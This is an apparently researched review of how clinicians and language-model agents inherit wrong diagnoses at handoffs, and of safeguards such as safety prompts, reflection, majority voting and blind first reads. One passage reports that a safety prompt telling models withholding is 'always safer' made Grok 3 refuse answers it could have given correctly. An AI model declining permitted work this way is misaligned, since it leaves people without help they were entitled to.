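Three AI systems from 2025 and 2026 try to do part of what a structured handoff does for people. The first combines the sender's report with an automatic record. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a computer game loosely based on a hospital floor. Thirteen university students had ten minutes to fetch items and carry messages for five "patients", then five minutes to write a report for the next player. The game's log recorded their movements and deliveries but not what the characters told them.

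The system builds a new report in four steps:

1. It converts the log and the student's report into short statements of the same form, such as "Oliver is in room 2".
2. It compares the two sets and marks each statement as confirmed by both, present in only one, or in conflict.
3. It removes statements that later events have overtaken. "Lily needs medication 1" disappears once the log shows that she received it.
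4. A language model writes the report from the statements that remain.

Bishop and colleagues scored each report by how much searching it would save the next player and how much effort its false statements would waste. The median penalty for false statements was 46 for the system's reports using GPT-4.1-mini, 136 for the students' own reports, and 180 for summaries GPT-4.1-mini wrote when simply given the log and the student's report. The two kinds of AI report saved similar amounts of searching, so the structure mainly reduced errors.

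That advantage disappeared with a newer model. GPT-5.6-terra did about as well when it summarized the two sources directly (median total cost 203, lower is better) as when it used the four steps (median 233). In a game this simple, the structure seems mainly to have made up for the older model's weakness. No one in the study continued the game from a report, so the scores are only estimates of usefulness.

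Some of the system's assumptions would be dangerous in a hospital. The game's log was always correct, whereas the patient's record contains the misleading label. The third step works for deliveries, but a newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better than an older one. Applied to diagnoses, that step would replace "short of breath, cause unclear" with "acute heart failure" just because someone wrote the second entry later.

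The system tracked the source of every statement but did not show the sources in the finished report, so a reader could not tell which statements the log supported and which relied on a student's memory. The system also left out advice and warnings, which made up an average of 35% of the clauses in the students' reports. In a hospital handoff, advice and warnings would include many of the contingency plans.

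### Blocking a diagnosis until the history is complete

The second system tries to prevent premature closure by delaying the diagnosis until a model has asked about the symptom in detail. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (Srivastava, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses eight standard topics for describing a symptom: onset, location, duration, character, what makes it better or worse, whether it spreads, timing and severity. One model interviews the patient, and a program makes it continue if it tries to finish before covering all eight. After 15 turns, the diagnosis goes ahead even if some topics haven't been covered.

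The researchers tested this on 150 written exam cases, with Llama 3.1 70B playing both the clinicians and the patients.

| Version | Average topics covered, out of 8 | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, one diagnostic answer | 2.4 | 38.0% |
| Gate, one diagnostic answer | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Gate, five diagnostic answers | 6.7 | 49.3% |

Srivastava and colleagues report that the full system improved accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. The gain appeared only when the model answered five times and a case counted as correct if any of the five answers included the right diagnosis, which gave the model more chances to be right. With the gate alone, accuracy was lower than without it, though the difference could be chance. The researchers did not test five answers without the gate, so the gate may have contributed nothing to the gain.

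The program also ticks off a topic when the model asks about it, even if the patient doesn't know the answer. All eight topics describe the main symptom, so an agent could complete the list for the woman's breathlessness without learning about her week in bed or her calf. A gate for breathless patients would also need questions that check for the causes doctors most fear missing, such as whether the patient has recently been immobile or has pain in one leg.

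A separate check flags uncertain cases by measuring how evenly the five answers' diagnoses are spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score can mean that the answers disagree, or only that each one lists several diagnoses. If all five answers named the same three diagnoses, each diagnosis would make up a third of the total and the score would be 1, despite complete agreement. The average score was 0.93, and the system flags anything above 0.5, so it must have flagged at least 85% of cases. A warning that appears that often would not help a doctor decide which patients to review.

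### Letting agents question a handoff

The third system, AgentAsk (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to the useful part of the receiver's synthesis. It is a small language model that reads each message sent between AI agents and decides whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say.

To design it, they examined the messages in 824 logs of agents working together and sorted the errors into four types. In 29.1% of the errors, the sender left out a necessary detail, as when the triage nurse omitted the week in bed. In 36.8%, the sender passed on a wrong result as fact, as with "acute heart failure". Another 27.3% involved a name or reference that two agents understood differently, and in 6.8% an agent received a task it was not suited to.

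Adding AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems raised their average scores by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Using GPT-5 in the same role raised them by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but it took longer and cost more. The tests covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and none involved patients. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old model.

AgentAsk resolved 82.5% of missing details and 75.4% of wrong results with a single question. But an error counted as resolved when AgentAsk did not ask again, so these figures partly reflect its own assessment. Errors would probably be harder to notice in medicine. A missing unit in a calculation is easy to spot, but "acute heart failure" is a complete and plausible statement, so the receiver needs a reason to doubt it.

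Lin and colleagues also trained AgentAsk to avoid unnecessary questions. On one programming test, a version trained without the penalty for repeated questions was slower and scored 2.2 points lower. Avoiding unnecessary questions would matter even more on a ward, because doctors would soon ignore an agent that queried every note. The agents in these tests could also answer immediately, but the emergency physician who treated the woman in bed 12 may have gone home. An agent would have to ask what the physician saw before the shift ended.

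### A sample handoff for bed 12

The emergency physician could have given the handoff below to a ward doctor or a triage agent. It keeps the I-PASS elements but separates what people observed from what they concluded. The times and thresholds are illustrative.

| Part | Entry | Source or person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs close watching; still breathing fast | Emergency physician, 4:00 p.m. |
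| Observation | Breathing rate 22; pulse 96 while taking a beta-blocker | Triage nurse, 1:10 p.m. |
| Observation | Spent most of the past week in bed after a fall | Daughter, to triage nurse, 1:10 p.m. |
| Observation | Left calf aches | Patient, to emergency physician, 2:30 p.m. |
| Observation | Little to see on the calf; not measured against the other | Emergency physician, 2:30 p.m. |
| Observation | BNP high; no earlier result for comparison | Laboratory, 2:50 p.m. |
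| Treatment | Diuretic given at 3:00 p.m.; effect not yet clear | Emergency physician |
| Interpretation | Flare-up of heart failure, likely, because of her history and the BNP result (a clot can also raise BNP) | Emergency physician, 4:00 p.m. |
| Interpretation | Pulmonary embolism, possible; no test result yet | Emergency physician, 4:00 p.m. |
| Pending test | Chest X-ray report | Ward doctor to read by 5:00 p.m. |
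| Pending test | CT scan of the lung arteries, ordered at 3:50 p.m. | Ward doctor to call radiology if not done by 5:30 p.m. |
| Reopen the diagnosis if | The scan shows a clot or can't go ahead; the X-ray shows no excess fluid; she is no less breathless by 7:00 p.m.; her oxygen falls below 92%; her leg swells | Ward doctor |
| Receiver's question | Should she start treatment for a clot if the scan is late? | Ward doctor, to emergency physician, 4:05 p.m. |

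In the original case, nobody ordered the scan. Writing "possible; no test result yet" a few lines below the week in bed and the sore calf would make the missing scan hard to overlook. The patient's history of heart failure appears only once, as a reason for an interpretation, so a reader is less likely to count it again as a new finding. The format still depends on the nurse writing down what the daughter said.

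### Which fields have evidence behind them

The severity rating, the facts of the summary, the pending tasks and the plans for what might go wrong come from I-PASS. The hospital studies support these elements only as a package, with training, and for human receivers.

Some direct evidence from AI tests supports having authors state how sure they are. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, the models recovered most of their lost accuracy when the clinician expressed doubt. The case for naming each entry's source is an inference from the arithmetic of double counting. Bishop and colleagues' system used sources to find conflicts, but its reports didn't show the sources, so the experiment didn't test whether readers would benefit from seeing them.

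The case for separating observations from interpretations is also an inference. It rests on evidence that labels influence both doctors and models, but a model could read the two parts separately and still let the diagnosis affect how it interprets the findings. The evidence for having the receiver ask a question comes from AgentAsk, which used tasks far from medicine.

The conditions for reopening the diagnosis have the least evidence. They resemble I-PASS contingency plans, but those mostly cover what to do if the patient gets worse, not when to doubt the diagnosis. In Ling's experiment, the model usually corrected a wrong diagnosis once it received the most useful fact, so a list of conditions might help by prompting an agent to look for such facts. The list could also do harm if an agent treated it as complete. If the woman in bed 12 started coughing up blood, another possible sign of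 a clot, the agent would still have to reopen the diagnosis, even though none of the listed conditions applied.

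## Second looks, prompts and repeated sampling

A structured handoff changes the information the next reader receives, while other safeguards are meant to change how the reader uses it. Hospitals have taught doctors about bias, given them checklists and asked them to look at a case again. For language models, the equivalents are cautionary instructions, longer reasoning and repeated runs. These safeguards are intended to help someone who has read "acute heart failure" about the woman in bed 12 still consider a clot.

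### Teaching doctors about bias

Norman and colleagues concluded that teaching doctors to recognize biases does not reduce errors, and a trial published in 2014 supports this. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 senior medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases, one of which was ending the search after finding one problem. Another 46 students used the time for private study.

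More than three weeks later, both groups took an exam that included patients with two problems, such as a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger. After finding the first problem, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others searched for a second. When a patient had only one problem, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second one that did not exist.

The students therefore searched at least as often when there was nothing to find as when there was. Encouraging them to search more would mostly have added false diagnoses, as happened when Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions. However, the trial was not randomized and was only large enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

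A reminder at the moment of decision did not help doctors get more cases right in one randomized online trial, though it might still work better than a seminar weeks earlier. O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a reminder called SLOW. After each of ten cases, doctors in the SLOW group had to say whether they were sure, what was missing, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. They got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 in the control group. In a case built around diagnostic momentum, four of 37 doctors with the tool and three of 37 without it were right.

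Only 76 of the 300 people who signed up gave usable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The tool also barely slowed people down. The SLOW group took about two minutes longer over all ten cases, and that difference could be due to chance.

In separate interviews, doctors and students liked the tool, and considering the opposite often led them to a safer plan even when their diagnosis didn't improve. A safer plan would be enough for the woman in bed 12, because a physician who still thinks heart failure is more likely can order the scan anyway.

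### General and specific checklists

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes checklists of general questions, such as "what else can it be?", from lists of possible diagnoses or steps for a particular problem. It describes an experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students one kind or the other. The general checklist, which included a diagnostic time-out (a deliberate pause to reconsider), did not improve accuracy on easy or difficult cases. The specific checklist improved accuracy on the difficult ones. On easy cases, using a checklist made students less accurate.

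AHRQ considers specific checklists more promising but notes that the evidence is thin. In one of the two studies that directly compared both kinds, neither clearly helped doctors read electrocardiograms. AHRQ concludes that diagnostic checklists are not ready for clinical use, partly because too little research has examined whether the checklists cause time pressure and unnecessary diagnoses.

A later meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), is more favorable. It pooled 29 experiments on checklists and similar aids, with 2,732 participants. Without three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29). With a benefit that size, a randomly chosen doctor using a tool would do better than a randomly chosen doctor without one about 56% of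 the time. The researchers call the improvement clinically important and recommend routine use, but they could not identify anything that made some tools work better than others.

### Telling a model not to guess

Developers can put a similar reminder into a model's instructions, where the model can't skip it. Handler and colleagues ran their tests of premature closure twice, the second time with a safety prompt. For the exam questions, the prompt told models to abstain unless they were highly confident in one option, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess."

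On the questions with no correct option, the average rate of choosing an answer anyway fell from about 70% to 48% on both exams. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on the US questions, but it also lost accuracy on questions that did have a correct answer, apparently because it had become more reluctant to answer any question.

The other four models did better. With the prompt, their rate of wrong commitment fell from about 70% to 52%, while their accuracy on ordinary questions fell by an average of only one percentage point. If losing a correct answer is as bad as giving a wrong one, the prompt does more good than harm once about 5% of questions have no good answer. Half the questions in the experiment had none, which is probably a far higher share than in a hospital, but the prompt would still be worth using.

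The effect was smaller in the written conversations, where inappropriate answers fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. The safety prompt's wording may explain part of the difference. In low-risk conversations, a model failed if it did not ask for missing details, but the prompt had no instruction to ask. Its instructions were to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and otherwise to "express that uncertainty clearly rather than speculating." The original instruction to be clear and direct also stayed in place. An instruction to ask for missing details might have reduced inappropriate answers further.

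The prompt worked better where it did describe the desired behavior. On messages that could signal an emergency, Grok 3's failure rate fell from 19.6% to 6.1% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 12.3% to 4.5%. When the models had enough information, they asked for details or sent the patient elsewhere 3.5% of the time with or without the safety prompt, so it did not make them noticeably more hesitant.

The safety prompt lowered failure rates by 9 to 20 percentage points on the requests that physicians had designed to provoke unsafe answers, but every model still failed more than half the time. Even with the prompt, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the discharge notes for the child with appendicitis. A user's explicit order apparently outweighed a general instruction to be careful. A physician's order to continue the diuretic might also outweigh such an instruction for an agent on a ward.

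### Looking at the case again

Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues developed a more demanding method for doctors, called deliberate reflection. The doctor gives a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and the findings that should be present but aren't. The doctor then does the same for each alternative diagnosis. For the woman in bed 12, the sore calf would not fit heart failure and would be the first finding listed in support of a clot.

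*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* reports that two reviews, including *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* by Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), placed deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful methods. Part of that reputation comes from an experiment with 36 residents in Rotterdam, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010). The residents first worked through six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight others, four of which looked like earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using deliberate reflection.

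Second-year residents' average score on the four misleading cases rose from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, and first-year residents' from 2.03 to 2.31. But all of them were seeing the cases for the second time, and no comparison group reread them without the lists, so some of the gain may come from the extra reading. Two physicians at Tufts Medical Center, quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), objected that the researchers had not considered how much time reflection takes. They added that doctors would have to use reflection selectively, and that nobody had shown how to tell when a mental shortcut has become a bias.

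The bias in that experiment came from recent cases, but reading about a disease can be enough to produce it. *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* reports that residents who had read a Wikipedia entry about a disease six hours earlier scored 0.56 on cases resembling that disease and 0.70 on cases resembling one they had not read about. A diagnosis inherited from a colleague may be harder to set aside, because it is about the patient being treated and usually has some basis.

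Kathryn Lambe's team wrote the other favorable review but later found no benefit in its own trial. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students to give their first impression of four cases, or to reflect and list either two or six alternative diagnoses. Final accuracy was 0.47 for first impressions, 0.42 with two alternatives and 0.41 with six. Reflection led students to correct 30 wrong diagnoses but to replace 40 correct ones with wrong ones.

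The students may have had less to gain than experienced doctors, since beginners tend to reason step by step anyway. But those who reflected included the right diagnosis somewhere on their list in about 70% of cases, compared with 47% for those who gave only a first impression. They had more chances to be right, so they would be expected to do better on this measure. A longer list is still useful if the doctor tests for the dangerous conditions on it, for example by ordering a scan for a clot listed second.

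An eye-tracking experiment suggests that a useful second look involves spending more time on the findings that point to the correct diagnosis. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents who overturned a wrong suggestion spent longer looking at those findings, while residents who kept it did not. The experiment can't show whether the longer look came before or after residents suspected the correct diagnosis, since someone who already suspects a clot will naturally look longer at the calf.

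The strongest positive result comes from practice in distinguishing specific diseases. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues had 91 Brazilian residents list the findings that distinguish similar-looking diseases and check their lists against experts'. Half practiced on causes of jaundice and half on causes of chronic diarrhea. A week later, the researchers exposed each resident to a misleading case from one of the two groups of diseases.

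On the cases that the misleading case could distort, residents who had practiced on that group of diseases scored 0.40, and those who had practiced on the other group scored 0.24. On the remaining cases, the practice made no significant difference. It helped residents avoid a particular confusion but didn't make them better at diagnosis in general, so a hospital would have to repeat it for breathlessness, chest pain and every other common complaint.

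For a model, the equivalent would be a prompt listing the findings that separate heart failure from a clot in the lung. Models already have this knowledge, so the list could help only by making them check for the findings. Handler and colleagues used general warnings, so their results don't show whether a specific list would work better.

### Longer reasoning

Letting a model write more reasoning before it answers is the AI version of slowing down. It is doubtful that extra time helps doctors. Sherbino and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which the diagnoses that took longest were the least accurate, though that may only mean that hard cases take longer.

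A model can run the same case at several settings, which removes this problem. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 working alone listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of answers without reasoning and in 82.5% with more reasoning. Reasoning also made GPT-5 harder to mislead. Its overlap with the clinician's harmful next steps increased by 15.5 percentage points without reasoning, but by only 4.5 to 6.5 points with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained no consistent protection from longer reasoning, however, so a hospital can't assume that a model's slower setting is safer.

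Reasoning had a drawback when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician was right. In the argument experiments, reasoning cut the model's acceptance of correct arguments from 86.4% to 26.3%, so a ward doctor who had found the clot would usually have failed to change the model's answer.

Part of this difference may arise because the comparison counted only cases that the model first got wrong. A model that solves more cases is left with harder ones, in which the written findings may favor the wrong answer. The simulated clinicians also argued only from facts the model already had. A model that keeps its answer after a new argument about old facts might still change it after a new scan result.

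Lopez and colleagues suggest treating such a model as a separate second opinion instead of debating with it. This works if a clinician makes the final decision. If an agent carries out its own plan, clinicians need a way to overrule it without having to persuade it.

### Flagging doubt

The person handing over can also warn the model that the inherited diagnosis may be wrong. Lopez and colleagues tested three such warnings with GPT-5 (without reasoning), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first put a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's notes, the second told the model that its user was inexperienced and prone to mistakes, and the third did both.

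These warnings restored most or all of the correct diagnoses that the models had dropped from their lists after reading flawed notes. As with Lambe's students, getting the correct diagnosis ranked first was harder. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked it first hardly more often with a warning than without one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 35.9% to between 40% and 43%.

The table shows how many of the clinician's harmful steps the three models repeated, on average, before and after the warnings. Each case ran 20 times. "Any run" means the step appeared at least once, and "most runs" means it appeared in more than half.

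| Possible harm | Any run, no warning | Any run, with warning | Most runs, no warning | Most runs, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1% | 20.7% | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% | 19.0% | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% | 23.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% | 23.5% | 3.7% | 2.9% |

The warnings sharply reduced the milder harms, but potentially fatal steps fell much less. GPT-5 improved least. It repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps at least once without a warning (11 of 27), and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one (10 to 14). With so few steps, the apparent increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the warnings reliably reduced these repeats.

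One possible reason is that GPT-5 would have proposed some of these steps without the clinician, so telling it to distrust the note wouldn't remove them.

In this experiment, the warning did not make the models ignore good advice. When the clinician's list was correct, they benefited just as much with the warning as without it. It is therefore reasonable to mark every inherited diagnosis as provisional, even when the sender feels sure. But if every note carries the same disclaimer, staff can't use it to tell a doubtful diagnosis from a solid one, so the sender should also write down the reason for any doubt.

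### Keeping what most runs agree on

A hospital can also run a model many times on the same patient and keep only the recommendations that recur. Lopez and colleagues applied such a filter to all 21 model variants, keeping a next step only if it appeared in more than 10 of the 20 runs. The share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the share of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. For 10 of the 21 variants, no potentially fatal step passed the filter.

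The starting figures exaggerate the benefit, however, because they count any step that appeared in even one run. A dangerous step that appears in two of 20 runs counts toward the 32.1%, but a doctor who ran the model once would have only a 10% chance of seeing it. The filter can also make a dangerous step more likely to reach the doctor. If a step appears in 12 of 20 runs, a single answer has a 60% chance of containing it, but the filtered answer always does. A fair comparison would use the average rate in single answers as the starting figure.

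The filter also removes good ideas. When the models had read expert advice, it kept 73.1% of the helpful steps and discarded 20.5%. If the woman in bed 12 needed a CT scan and eight of 20 runs proposed it, the filter would delete that suggestion.

A lower threshold for dangerous conditions might avoid this, but letting a single run trigger a review would cause too many false alarms. If each run had a 5% chance of suggesting a clot for no good reason, 20 runs would produce at least one such suggestion for 64% of patients. Requiring five runs to suggest a clot would cut false alarms to below 1% of patients and still catch a scan proposed in eight runs. These figures hold only if the runs are independent, and Lopez and colleagues did not test different thresholds for different kinds of step.

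### Why repeated runs share errors

Runs of the same model on the same notes are usually far from independent. If a model gives a wrong diagnosis in 30% of single answers, the value of a majority vote depends on how those errors are distributed across cases.

| How the errors are spread over 100 patients | Wrong in a single answer | Wrong after a majority vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each run has a 30% chance of error for every patient | 30 | about 2 |
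| Each run has a 90% chance of error for 25 patients and 10% for the other 75 | 30 | about 25 |

In the first row, the errors are random, so other runs outvote them. In the second, the notes of 25 patients contain something that misleads nearly every run, so voting mostly confirms the mistake. A doctor who saw 20 answers of "heart failure" might feel very sure, even though all 20 came from one misleading line. Treating those answers as separate evidence is the double counting described earlier.

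The results from the most easily steered models look more like the second row. After the filter, GPT-4o still repeated eight of the 27 potentially fatal steps (29.6%), and LLaMA 3.3 70B repeated nine (33.3%). Ling's repeat runs with DeepSeek also rarely changed whether a diagnosis was correct.

Using several different models should help when errors come from one model's peculiarities, but it would help less when they come from the notes, because every model reads the same label. Lopez and colleagues tested models from five companies, and the flawed lists significantly hurt 14 variants, including at least one from each company. At least one reader has to work without the label to give an opinion that doesn't depend on it.

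### A blind first read

In a blind first read, the model sees the observations and test results but not what anyone concluded from them. It records its own list of diagnoses and next steps before it sees the earlier conclusions. For the woman in bed 12, it would read about her breathing rate, her week in bed, her calf and the BNP result, but the diagnosis of "acute heart failure" would be hidden. Her history of heart failure would stay visible because it is a fact about her.

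Lopez and colleagues recommend this order for models that agree too easily, but it was not among the safeguards they tested. In their experiments, models gained an average of 20.4 points from reading a correct list and lost an average of 5.4 from reading a flawed one, so reading the list helps whenever it contains the right diagnosis more than about 21% of the time. If clinicians' lists are right for 80 of 100 patients, an agent that never sees them would miss the diagnosis for about 15 more patients than one that reads them.

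That calculation applies to an agent whose answer stands alone. If a doctor sees both lists, a model that copies the clinician's correct diagnosis adds nothing, so only the patients the clinician got wrong matter. GPT-5 without reasoning listed the right diagnosis in 75.5% of answers when it worked alone and 65.1% after seeing a flawed list. For the 20 patients whose clinician missed the diagnosis, it would find about 15 working alone and 13 after seeing the clinician's list. Both figures are probably too high, since clinicians tend to miss the harder cases, but the model still does better working alone.

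Withholding the clinician's diagnosis from the model creates more disagreements that someone has to resolve. If the clinician was right and the model's diagnosis differs, the patient may get an unnecessary scan or wait while two people discuss it. In an emergency with an obvious cause, that delay could do more harm than showing the model the clinician's diagnosis.

Answering first also doesn't protect the model's answer once it sees the other opinion. GPT-4o, for example, gave up nearly all of its correct diagnoses when the simulated clinician challenged them. Lopez and colleagues warn that anchoring can return whenever someone combines the two opinions. The system should therefore save the blind answer, show it unchanged beside the later one, and require the model to name the finding that justified any change. If the only new item was the heading "acute heart failure", a doctor could see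 that the model had no new information about the patient.

Researchers could test the method directly by randomly assigning the same cases to a blind first read or to the full notes from the start. They would need to include correct and incorrect inherited diagnoses in realistic proportions, and to count unnecessary tests as well as missed diagnoses. Cases taken from real charts would also show how much a diagnosis still influences the reader after it is hidden. The woman's physician ordered a BNP test and no D-dimer because he or she already suspected heart failure, so even with every diagnosis removed, her chart would contain mostly evidence about her heart.

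## Clinicians supervising triage agents, and testing before use

The usual plan for catching an agent's mistakes is to have a nurse or physician approve its recommendations. This works only if the supervisor notices when the agent is wrong. Inherited errors are among the hardest to notice, because the supervisor often reads the same incorrect note the agent relied on. If an agent puts the woman in bed 12 at level 3 because of "history of CHF", a nurse who checks that level against the triage note will find nothing wrong.

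### Two readers of one note

A second reader catches most errors only if the two readers tend to be wrong about different patients. Suppose 1,000 patients need urgent care and 100 of them have a misleading note. The agent under-triages 80% of those 100, and a nurse working alone under-triages 60%. Each makes a mistake on 5% of the other 900.

| | Under-triaged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| By the agent alone | 125 |
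| By the nurse alone | 105 |
| By both, if their errors were unrelated | 13 |
| By both, because they read the same notes | 50 |

A hospital that multiplied the two error rates would expect 13 patients to be missed by both readers. The true number is 50, about four times as high, and 48 of those patients have a misleading note.

A supervisor does better with information the agent lacks. A nurse can get it by asking the patient in bed 12 about their legs, but a physician who approves recommendations from a desk has only the chart.

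Bedside judgment doesn't always add much to a model's predictions. Mount Sinai Health System compared how well a risk model and more than 500 nurses predicted which emergency patients would need admission, over nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that adding the nurses' predictions did not make the model significantly more accurate. But that result is an average over all patients, and it could hide the few for whom a nurse's bedside judgment would have mattered.

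The agent's answer also becomes an early label for the next clinician. Once the nurse accepts level 3, the chart shows a nurse-approved level, and the physician may not know that it came from a model's reading of three words. The physician could count the note and the level as two opinions. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that an agent's wrong judgment can also carry into its own later steps. An agent that has settled on heart failure might request a heart ultrasound and schedule more diuretic, and by evening those orders would make the diagnosis look well established.

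### Physicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of this bias in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

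Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, so the loss on the affected cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The loss among those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger still.

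The comparison group had correct advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that group received. The trial therefore can't show how much worse the other physicians did than they would have done alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

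Researchers can separate the two effects by recording each physician's answer before and after the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues did this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The advice came from CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical literature and ran on the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

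Those 23 are only 3% of the 736 decisions, but a supervisor matters most when the machine is wrong and the human is right. This was the case in 48 decisions, and the physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of them (35%). When CORA was right and they were wrong, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. If the nurse in the earlier illustration followed the agent's advice at these rates, about 96 of the 1,000 urgent patients would be under-triaged, slightly fewer than the 105 for the nurse alone but far more than the 13 a hospital might expect.

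A lower figure from pathology also depends on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts overturned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Those 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

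CORA's sources made its wrong answers more persuasive. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have judged the sources more generously. Still, a hospital that shows the source of each statement should expect this side effect. An agent could accurately cite the high BNP result to support "acute heart failure", even though a clot can also raise BNP.

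### Experience, trust and teamwork

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Nurses could come to trust a triage agent in the same way after it has been right for months, although they may react differently to an agent they use every day than to a simulated product.

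People may not be able to tell whether an AI has helped or misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Asking nurses how much an agent influenced them would therefore reveal little about whether it misled them.

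If clinicians reliably caught a model's errors, a clinician working with a model should do better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* summarizes two randomized trials, by Goh and colleagues (2025) and Everett and colleagues (2026), that found no clear advantage of this kind. In the Everett trial, clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized trials used fixed written cases or structured tasks. These take away the clinician's main advantage, the ability to examine the patient.

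The trials may also overstate how often a supervisor would catch an inherited error. In the Pakistani trial, the AI's recommendation was wrong but the case information was sound, so a physician could find the mistake by reading the case carefully. For the woman in bed 12, the case information itself is misleading, so a careful reading may not reveal the error.

This limits a promising safeguard too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models from other companies or model families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points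 higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Other models can easily spot an error that someone has added to a recommendation. But if "acute heart failure" is in the record, all of the models read it, and the light might well be green even when the recommendation is wrong.

### Risk scores in working hospitals

Most evidence from working emergency departments is about risk scores, not agents. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that recommends a triage level to nurses in three departments of one US health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and uses the same data to estimate its financial effect.

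The tool takes the patient's age, sex, vital signs, chief complaint, active medical problems and how they arrived. It then estimates the patient's chances of dying or needing intensive care, of needing emergency surgery, and of being admitted. It recommends level 1 or 2 for patients at high risk of needing intensive care or surgery, and sorts the rest into levels 3 to 5 by their chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a written explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level.

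The tool would count heart failure as an active medical problem for the woman in bed 12. It learned to predict patient outcomes, so her heart failure would probably raise her estimated risk, whereas a human reader might use it to explain away her breathlessness. But the tool has no input for a week in bed or a sore calf, and it can't ask her about either.

The researchers compared the 180 days before and after each department's launch, which came between May 2021 and April 2023.

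| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
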